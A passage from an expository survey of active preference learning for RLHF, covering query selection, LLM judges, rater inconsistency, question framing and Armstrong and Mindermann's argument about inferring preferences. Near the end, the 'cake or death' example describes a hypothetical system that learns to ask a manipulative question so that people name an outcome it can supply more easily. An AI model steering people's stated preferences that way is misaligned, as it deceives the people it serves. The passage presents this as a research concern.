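The two rules that select for a large gap in quality reduced the number of labels needed. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better DPO model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match a full set collected without active selection, which is about a third fewer. Picking the most uncertain comparison did worse than random for DPO. For reward models it did better by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant.

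The method in the last row, always preferring the larger Qwen model's answer, needs no labels and gave the best DPO result. But it failed badly for reward models and did much worse with two related training methods than with DPO. The selection rules held up better across these changes. They saved only labels, since the system still had to produce 30 answers to every prompt.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active querying did not consistently save labels. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate answers. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's answers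 were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. The baseline picked pairs at random under the same labelling budget.

Skywork, a strong reward model used as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's on around 50 to 60% of prompts, with no meaningful difference between active and random selection. With a smaller version of GPT-5 as judge, active selection did worse than random on one of the models. Each round of selecting and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

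Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value. The random runs varied greatly because only some collapsed. Selection seems to have prevented the collapses without producing answers that the judges liked meaningfully better.

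A third study falls between these two. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and had the reward model PairRM label comparisons in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly with the best selection setting and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. All five selection settings beat random selection at both points. But random selection did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the gap.

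### What could explain the difference

Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models need so little steering that almost any comparisons will work. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tulu 3 is larger than any model they trained and still gained a great deal from selection.

The pools of candidate answers probably matter more. Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models differed widely in ability, so a random pair might contain two good answers, two bad ones or one of each, and a selection rule had varied pairs to choose from. In online DPO, one model writes all the candidates at one stage of its training. Oh and colleagues think such a pool is already informative enough to choose pairs at random. It may also be that the pool contains few strong contrasts for any rule to find. In both cases, the pairs differ less in how useful they are to label, as with the robot whose queries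 all weighed quiet against the rug.

It is tempting to say that one study selected for large gaps and the other for uncertainty, but the active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also looked for gaps at its second step. It took them from the model in training. DPO treats a language model as containing an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. When training begins, the two models are identical, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero and every gap is zero too. The gaps become informative only as training proceeds. Melikidze and colleagues estimated gaps with a separate set of reward models, which they updated after every batch of labels.

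Pairs with a large gap in quality help DPO because their labels are reliable. When two answers are almost equally good, the labels split nearly evenly and mostly cancel out. Rules that target the two best answers or unpredictable labels tend to pick these close pairs.

This also limits what we can conclude about ambiguous rewards from the one-sixth figure. Comparing a plainly good answer with a plainly bad one is like the household robot's obvious query, which has no information gain. The comparison can still train a language model by pushing it towards good answers, but it doesn't help settle which of two rival reward functions is right. The strong result for the label-free Qwen rule suggests the same limit, since we wouldn't expect the difference between a large and a small model to reveal what a particular person values.

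The choice of evaluator affects both studies. Over half of the advantage of Melikidze and colleagues' sampling rule over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answer quality. In mathematics, the rule led by only about three points. A judge's verdicts can also be misleading. When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a weak reward model, as the judge, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons even though their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

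All three studies used models as annotators. Unlike people, models label every pair they receive, don't get tired and don't form new views because they were asked. These experiments can therefore measure how quickly a learner recovers fixed preferences, but not whether the selected questions are harder for people or change what people want. Studies that asked people both selected and random questions, such as Myers and colleagues' driving experiment, have been much smaller.

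### What can be proved about the saving

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove a limit on how many labels a learner needs to predict the preferred option in every pair from a fixed set, with probability at least $1-\delta$ of getting them all right. For each pair, a list of numbers $z$ describes how the two options differ, and the person's weights $\theta$ turn these numbers into a reward difference, $z^\top\theta$. The learner only needs the sign of this difference.

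Many earlier methods ask where the estimate is least certain. Zhao and Jun point out that a very uncertain estimate may need no more questions if every plausible value is positive. A fairly precise estimate may need more if its range includes zero. Their measure of difficulty is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{V_\lambda(z)}{(z^\top\theta)^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of questions spent on each pair and $V_\lambda(z)$ measures how much uncertainty that division leaves about the pair. The main term in their bound on the number of labels grows in proportion to $\rho^*$.

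For example, suppose there are $d$ pairs and an answer about one reveals nothing about the others. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. After $n$ answers about a pair, the error in its estimated difference is around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the close pair needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ answers. A method that chooses questions only by uncertainty spreads them almost evenly across the pairs, so it needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ answers in total. Zhao and Jun's method needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ because it drops the easy pairs early. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

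The paper also proves that no method can do very much better on the main term. If the person never favours an option by more than about 95 to 5, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the corresponding lower bound. If that limit is raised to 99.3 to 0.7, $\rho^*$ is at most 19 times the lower bound.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and some set of weights describes the person exactly. If the owner cares about a sleeping baby and no feature mentions the cot, the theorem doesn't apply.
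- The person's answers follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry. The method also asks about the same pair many times and treats each answer as a fresh draw, while real people remember what they said.
- No pair is an exact tie. For an owner who cares equally about quiet and the rug, the trade-off query has a difference of zero, so the number of answers needed is infinite.
- The designers know in advance a limit on how lopsided the person's choices can be.

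The method also has to ask all the questions from its main phase a second time, because its final guarantee is valid only if the questions are chosen without looking at the answers.

For tests on human judgements, Zhao and Jun used a simpler rule. For each pair of answers, they measured how far the range of plausible differences extended on either side of zero, then chose the pair whose shorter side was longest. The labels came from an existing Anthropic dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, so nobody answered new questions. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer on top of it, revealing 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the resulting reward model was more accurate with this rule than with random choice or any of four other selection methods. It also picked better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, although some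 of the differences were within the margin of error.

Close pairs are the most valuable to label in Zhao and Jun's setting but among the least useful in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly predicted pair as a failure, however little the person cares about it. If the goal is only good behaviour, getting a near-tie wrong does almost no harm. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they don't know how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

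### Uncertainty estimates for larger reward models

Most of these rules need an estimate of what the reward model doesn't know, which takes more computing resources as models grow. The number of entries in a full record of how the uncertainties in a network's weights are related is the square of the number of weights, so a reward model with 8 billion weights needs $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses 200 numbers to stand in for the weights, so its record needs only 40,000. Its method, PreferenceEKF, also learns from each new answer without going back over the old ones. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative.

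PreferenceEKF's stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than four other methods' did on one measure, and came second on another. Active querying needs this match because an overconfident model will skip the cases where labels would help most. But the reward models in the main tests were small, with two layers of 64 units, and a program supplied most of the labels. The method also has to store a table that converts the 200 numbers back into all the network's weights. For a network with 8 billion weights, that table would have 1.6 trillion entries.

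With labels from crowd workers, neither PreferenceEKF nor its rivals predicted the choices well, which the researchers blame on disagreement between the workers. PreferenceEKF represents its estimate as a single bell curve, which suits one person with one set of preferences. If half the workers care about quiet and half about the rug, the curve may centre on a compromise that describes none of them. Better predictions also did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Agents trained on the rewards learned from each method's selected questions all performed about equally well.

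### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Designers can also save human labels by sending difficult questions to a language model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 6,766 comparisons from a human preference dataset. When the reward model is unsure about a new comparison, the system sends it to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering.

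On the RewardBench test set, the reward model alone ranked 87.3% of pairs correctly. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% to the judge raised this to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random gave 87.5%. The uncertain pairs took the judge longer, but the method was still economical: it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, and random choice needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The gains were larger on RM-Bench, a harder test set, and very uneven across subjects:

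| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 59.5% | 54.2% | 91.2% |
| 44%, at random | 70.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 91.6% |
| 44%, most uncertain | 73.2% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 92.7% |
| All | 76.8% | 95.7% | 87.8% | 92.0% |

The judge helped most in mathematics and code, where careful reasoning can show which answer is right. It barely changed the safety results, though the reward model was already doing well there.

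Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by another language model, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge had handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training. It won 28.5% when the judge had handled a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, and 28.1% with no judge.

This saves calls to an expensive judge. The experiment didn't test whether fewer human labels would have been enough to train the reward model. It used the judge's answers to train the language model but not to update the reward model, so a similar pair would trigger another call.

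The system's measure of uncertainty rises when a pair is unlike the comparisons in the reward model's training data, not when people's values conflict. Xu and colleagues chose this measure because some uncertainty comes from human preferences themselves, and a better judge may not reduce it. A familiar case can therefore stay with the reward model even if people's values conflict on it. In the robot's flat, the system might send the decision about the new lamp to the judge and leave the one about the rug to the reward model.

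Even when the system refers the right case, the judge only predicts what people would prefer. It may predict better than the owner whether muddy wheels will stain wool, but it cannot determine how much this owner minds a stain. If the owner's past choices fit two hypotheses, they still fit both after the judge answers. The answer reflects whatever the judge's training favours, possibly including the lean towards style over deeper values that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues suggest instead sending the system's most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their answers to the training data, but they did not try this.

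## How the wording of a question changes the answer

When two hypotheses fit every choice the owner has made, only the owner can settle which is right, so the robot has to ask in words. It could show the same two clips and ask either "Would you rather have a quiet route or a clean rug?" or "You'd like it nice and quiet, wouldn't you?" The Bradley-Terry model treats these as the same query because its formula contains only the rewards of the two routes, but sixty years of research on surveys and decisions give good reason to expect the owner's answer to depend on the wording.

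### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply that research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. They begin with Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that the answers looked almost random. Many of these people seem to have had no stable view to report. An answer from someone who has no opinion is called a *non-attitude*.

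People answer questions they have never considered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Even well-informed people do this, since they too meet questions that are new to them. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

With a *constructed preference*, by contrast, the person does care about something in the question, but forms the preference when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this view in 1995, and some of the evidence came from a 1971 study he did with Sarah Lichtenstein. They compared the gambles people chose with the amounts they bid for them, and found that people chose one gamble but bid more for the other. Such reversals cause a problem for a reward learner. If an owner picks the quiet route over the noisy one but then scores the noisy route 8 and the quiet one 6, no single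 reward function fits both answers.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 paper is the classic account of *framing*, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead people to make different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a treatment that can be described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. A robot could likewise tell its owner that a route stays off the rug on nine trips in ten, or that it crosses the rug on one trip in ten.

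*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. It also cites a study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

The political scientist John Zaller offers one explanation. People hold conflicting considerations about a topic and answer from the few that come to mind, and different wording brings different ones to mind. This also explains why a constructed preference is still useful. An owner who picks the quiet route in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for quiet, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. If the owner has a non-attitude instead, asking more times won't reveal a preference, because there is none.

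### Why ambiguous cases are the most exposed

One reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a leading phrase changes the answer more when the owner has no strong preference. Suppose the phrase has the same effect as one extra point of reward for the quiet route. An owner who already prefers that route by three points now picks it 98% of the time instead of 95%. An owner for whom the two routes are equal picks it 73% of the time instead of 50%, an increase about eight times as large.

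The other reason is that the cases are unfamiliar. Active querying selects cases that separate features which have always occurred together, and people have often never had to judge such cases. The household robot's owner has only watched routes that were both quiet and clear of the rug, so has not had to decide which matters more. Methods like ReQueST go further by generating hypothetical behaviour, so people have to judge events that have never happened to anyone.

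A case that is ambiguous to the system can still be clear to the person. An owner who can't stand wheel marks on wool will answer the trade-off query at once. Information gain favours questions like this, but only if the answer model picks out the ones the person can answer reliably. If the model assigns a 90% chance of a correct answer to any owner with a one-point preference, it will assign the same chance to an owner who has just made the preference up.

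Ghafouri and colleagues think that people comparing a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one usually have a stable preference to report. They are more concerned about judgements of qualities such as harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support, where the criteria are open to interpretation. Much of alignment work now involves such judgements.

### How often raters contradict themselves

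To see how often people score similar prompts inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains people's scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

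By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent, though both figures need qualification.

In PRISM, people scored the chatbot's answer, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt. In the rest, the person may have liked one answer more than the other. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and it was 54.9% on a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs.

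The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, scored by 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers themselves judged that one prompt deserved a higher harm score than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be exactly right. The three pairs they judged equivalent are the better test:

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | Share of people whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
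|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. The second and third rows have similar values in the last column, but the underlying problems are different. On the security question, people moved in both directions and the averages barely changed, so asking more people would remove most of the error. The wording of the reactor question lowered the average by 15 points, and a larger sample would make that average more precise without correcting the shift.

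The 15 points are an error only if the two reactor prompts are equivalent. One asks how to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms. The other asks how to maximise power output by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. Both requests are dangerous, but "maximise power output" sounds more like an engineer's goal, and a rater might reasonably have read it that way. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would help.

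For a stricter test, they narrowed the PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, the same answer and the same chatbot, with scores at least 15 points apart. That left 44 cases, which they sorted by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
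- Four looked like plain mistakes, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the question.
- One looked like a real but unsettled view. It concerned a chatbot that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, and the scores were 63 and 85.

These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them) are, because every case was chosen for being inconsistent. The sorting also used the type of content as a clue, so it is not very surprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was classed as a non-attitude. The evidence for non-attitudes therefore comes mostly from small talk, which an acquisition function is unlikely to select. For the kind of case that active querying targets, the danger in this sample was constructed preferences.

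### Filtering out the inconsistent raters

In the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, the researchers used another measure of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided how much the person's harm scores varied within the theme by how much they varied within random groups of the same number of prompts. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the person had a settled attitude to the theme, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference.

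People below the median on this ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than people above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out. That may be right, but the measure itself could produce some of the effect. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95 has almost no variation within the theme, and so counts as more consistent than someone who gives 90 to a request for methods and 30 to a request for warning signs, even though the second person read the prompts more carefully.

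An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five people per prompt. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of the pool, rather than the whole pool, changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. So the verdict on a fair number of prompts depends on who is on the panel. The simulation doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Screening people in advance by age, politics, education or personality wouldn't work, since these explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

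### Four checks, and what passes them

The underlying idea is that a real preference should survive changes that ought not to matter. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to test this:

| Check | What the designers compare | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at different times | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The same request in different words | A constructed preference |
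| Order | The same two options, swapped | Low effort, or an anchor on the first option |
| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | No coherent position on that value |

The cheapest way to check whether people answer consistently is to repeat 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that they don't remember their earlier answer. In the paper's example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Framing pairs, which ask the same question in two different wordings, cost more because somebody has to write them without changing the substance. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a valid pair, because the second also asks about completeness.

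An active learner built on the standard loop won't normally select any of these checks, because its answer model assumes that wording makes no difference. Under that assumption, a reworded question has the same information gain as an exact repeat, which is usually less than that of some question the robot hasn't asked yet. The designers have to set aside part of the query budget for checks and not let the acquisition function choose how to use it.

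None of the four checks detects a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the designers meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can answer the same way every time, whatever the wording or order, and pass all four checks, even though their scores measure three different things. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical tests of whether an item works differently for different groups. The checks also can't fix the problems they reveal. If a person had no preference, the designers can drop the answer but have nothing to replace it with.

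Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. Designers should throw out non-attitudes, but a constructed preference is still informative if the framing stays fixed. This is their answer to the objection that a better noise model would be enough without new categories, since designers already know how to give each rater and each item its own parameters. They add that ordinary noise models cope worst with errors that lean in one direction.

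The reply has more to it than this allows. A model can include a lean. Let $\Delta$ be the owner's real preference for the quiet route and $b_w$ the push from wording $w$, so that

$$P(\text{quiet}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta + b_w)}}$$

If the robot uses only one wording, it can learn only the sum $\Delta + b_w$. An owner with a one-point preference and no push picks the quiet route 73% of the time, and so does an owner with no preference and a one-point push. With two wordings, the robot can also learn the difference between their pushes. It still can't learn $\Delta$, because adding a point to $\Delta$ and subtracting one from both pushes changes no prediction. However many answers the robot collects, someone still has to declare one of the wordings neutral or state how the pushes balance out before it can learn $\Delta$.

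### Changing the question on purpose

If wording shifts answers, designers could choose wording that makes answers easier to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the answer model, instead of the usual approach of adjusting the model to fit people.

Participants watched pairs of short paths in a delivery game. Each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. The standard model of how people answer assumes that they compare *partial return*, the total reward along each path. A rival model assumes that they compare *regret*, how far the moves in each path fall short of the best possible ones.

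Partial return and regret can favour different clips. Suppose the destination is five moves away. One clip shows two moves in the wrong direction that pick up a coin, and the other shows two moves towards the destination. The first has a partial return of −1 and the second −2, so partial return favours the first. But the first leaves the vehicle seven moves from the destination, for a final total of 42, while the second can still reach the best possible total of 45. The regrets are therefore 3 and 0, so regret favours the second. Someone who thinks in terms of regret will pick the second clip, and a system that assumes partial return will treat that choice as evidence that coins matter less than they do.

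Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention, each against a control group. The first showed people each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. The second trained people to work out one of these quantities and use it to choose. The third changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

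| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

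Showing people the quantity is only a proof of concept, because designers who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training people looks practical but is tiring. People who learned to compute regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return. The control groups' choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

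Rewording the question takes no extra effort, but its effect was small and hard to predict. In a further test, tunnels in the game sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where each path was likely to leave them. The question didn't significantly move choices towards the intended model, but it did significantly move them towards the regret model. Since researchers who chose their wording carefully couldn't predict the effect of three extra words, it seems unwise to assume that a robot's improvised phrasing has no effect.

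For most interventions, the learned reward function also led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return in the original game. Their choices fitted the model closely, but the reward function learned from them was still poor.

### Measuring a preference or altering it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they don't change a person's reward function, only how people turn it into choices. That fairly describes their experiment, in which everyone learned the same point values beforehand. Mentioning immediate outcomes in the question doesn't change how much a participant values a coin they know is worth one point.

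It is harder to say the same about an owner and a rug, because the owner has no table of points to consult. Asking "Which route reflects better decision-making?" may lead an owner who would have picked the quiet route to think about carpet cleaning for the first time. The experiment can't show whether the question helps owners express a preference or gives them a new one, because it gave people their goals.

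Researchers could test whether the wording of a question changes a person's preference or only how they express it. They would ask some questions in the "immediate outcomes" wording and interpret the answers with the partial-return model, and ask others in the "decision-making" wording and interpret those answers with the regret model. If both sets of answers lead to the same reward function, the wording changed only how the person expressed the preference. If they lead to different ones, the wording changed the preference itself, or at least one of the answer models is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several datasets under different models, but for a different purpose, since each dataset can contain information that another lacks. For example, a partial-return dataset shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while a regret dataset shows that buying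 the ticket was a bad idea.

People's answers also depend on what they think the question is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that annotators often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. An owner who happily walks across the rug in shoes might still tell the robot to go around it. This answer could be stable and pass all four consistency checks. It is a distortion if the robot is supposed to act as the owner does, but it is what the designers should have been asking about if the robot is supposed to act as the owner thinks it should.

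### A leading question for the household robot

With neutral wording, the household robot's owner answers "quiet" to the trade-off query with probability 0.9 if only quiet matters (A), 0.1 if only the rug matters (B) and 0.5 if both matter equally (C). Suppose the robot instead asks, "You'd like it nice and quiet, wouldn't you?" and this raises the probabilities to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.8, but the robot still assumes the old ones.

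Let B be true. With neutral wording, two "quiet" answers in a row would happen 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. With the leading question, they happen 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The robot then applies Bayes' rule with the wrong numbers:

| Hypothesis | Before asking | After two "quiet" answers, assuming neutral wording | After the same answers, allowing for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: only quiet | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
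| B: only the rug | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| C: both equally | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

So if an owner cares only about the rug, there is a one in four chance that the robot ends up 86% sure they care only about quiet. Perfect information could then raise its expected reward by only 0.01, because it would change the robot's plan only if B were true. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.02, as in the earlier example, the robot stops asking and drives over the rug. If the robot had allowed for the wording, perfect information could have raised its expected reward by up to 0.17.

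Asking more questions in the same way doesn't help the robot. If B is true, about half the answers will be "quiet". The robot expects an even split from an owner who cares about both equally, so it settles on C. After five answers of each kind, it is 98% sure. If C is true, about 80% of the answers will be "quiet", and the robot settles on A. Whichever hypothesis is true, a long run of these questions never leads to B. Armstrong and Mindermann point to earlier work on this danger, in which a wrong model of a person's reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

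Even a robot that knew the true effect of its wording would do better to ask the neutral question, which has an information gain of 0.42 bits, against 0.17 for the leading one. Most of the leading question's value comes from the answer it discourages. The answer "quiet" raises the probability of A only from 0.40 to 0.51, while an owner who resists the hint and says "noisy" raises the probability of B to 0.77.

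These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two answers as independent. An owner who cares only about the rug, but repeats the first answer to seem consistent, has a one-half chance of saying "quiet" both times.

### Cake or death

The robot wrongly assumed that wording has no effect, but letting it notice the effect may not be enough. Armstrong argued this with a deliberately extreme example, in which a system is unsure whether people value cake or death. People say "cake" when asked in a dull way, but the system can also find a question so seductive that they say "death". If the system assumes that people are rational, no simple reward function explains both answers, but a slightly more complicated one does. This function rewards cake if the system asked the dull question and death if it asked the seductive one.

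That reward function fits everything people have said and correctly predicts what they will say next, but it records the effect of a manipulative question as part of what people value. If death is easier to supply than cake, the system now has a reason to ask the manipulative question. This danger grows when the system itself gains from one answer.

The household robot can reach the same conclusion with ordinary Bayesian updating if it also considers a hypothesis D, under which the owner wants quiet routes after a leading question and clean-rug routes after a neutral one. Suppose D starts with a probability of 1%, and owners still give the answer that matches their preference 90% of the time. If the robot hears "quiet" after each of four leading questions and then "noisy" after each of four neutral ones, the probability of D rises to 84%, because D predicts this clean split and none of the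 original hypotheses can explain it.

Forbidding reward functions that mention the robot's question could also exclude legitimate preferences. Once asked, the question is an event in the world like any other, and many legitimate preferences depend on what somebody said. For example, an owner may want the door left open because a guest asked for it. To rule out D while allowing preferences like the owner's, the system has to know that people can be irrational, recognise the question's influence on the answer as a case of irrationality, and have sound principles for how to ask. Some designs might learn those principles early enough to be safe, but the example of D is a reason not to assume that all of them would.

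### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preference from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without some further assumption, a system can't learn from people's behaviour which of their answers are mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. They show that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

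The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Suppose the owner picks the quiet route every time. Here are three explanations:

- The owner values quiet and chooses well.
- The owner hates quiet and reliably chooses the worst option.
- The owner wants nothing and picks quiet routes out of habit.

All three predict the same choices in every flat the owner will ever live in. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one over the hall door, which people could resolve by comparing complete episodes. Asking the owner "Do you really want quiet, or is it just habit?" doesn't get around the theorem either, because the reply is one more piece of behaviour for the planner to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann note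 that people's assessments of their own rationality also change with their history and with how someone presents the issue.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main claim is that this fails here. It measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into "this person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly", or into "this person wants nothing". Any sensible pair $(p, R)$ also has an opposite pair $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and pursues it backwards, and its program needs only two extra minus signs. A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify many facts about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than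 what they will pay for wine.

The last step is the weakest, and the paper offers it as a conjecture. The length of the sensible explanation matters only if some shorter program produces the same behaviour without it. If people act by pursuing wants with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might include those wants. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they add to that same program. A similar argument would also seem to undermine physics, where "the events that happened are the ones that had to happen" fits all the data too, yet most people still trust simplicity to find the laws of nature.

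This reply works better against the degenerate explanations than against the reversed one. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, it is shorter than its opposite by only about two minus signs, which is a small difference to rely on when inferring what somebody wants. A brain also may not divide neatly into wants and planning. If it doesn't, the simplest account of the behaviour may contain nothing that deserves to be called the reward.

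Another reply is that a designer can easily exclude the absurd explanations by hand, by telling the system that people are not perfectly rational, not perfectly anti-rational and not indifferent. Armstrong accepts that a couple of bits of information would do this, but expects nearly absurd explanations to take their place. He thinks a designer who excluded those as well would have more or less written out the right answer.

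The most practical reply is that people constantly infer each other's preferences and largely agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. For example, programmers who want to remove clickbait from a news feed can't identify it from clicks, because clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. So the programmers label examples by their own sense of what readers would want. This works as long as readers are like the programmers, and each correction that feels like fixing a bug adds a little more of the programmers' own judgement.

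Reward learning therefore remains possible under the theorem, but it requires an assumption that somebody has to choose. Under Bradley-Terry, for example, people pick the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out the owner who hates quiet and always chooses it. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is too strong because it treats systematic bias as random error. They hope for one that is weaker than Bradley-Terry but stronger than simplicity alone.

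One way to filter out answers produced by the wording is to trust only those that stay the same across several phrasings. This would reject hypothesis D and the preference for death, but also some answers that should be kept. Suppose the owner picks the noisy route until the robot mentions that the neighbour's baby sleeps behind that wall, and then picks the quiet one. The second question was leading, but it was also better because it told the owner something relevant.

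## When the system gains from one answer rather than another

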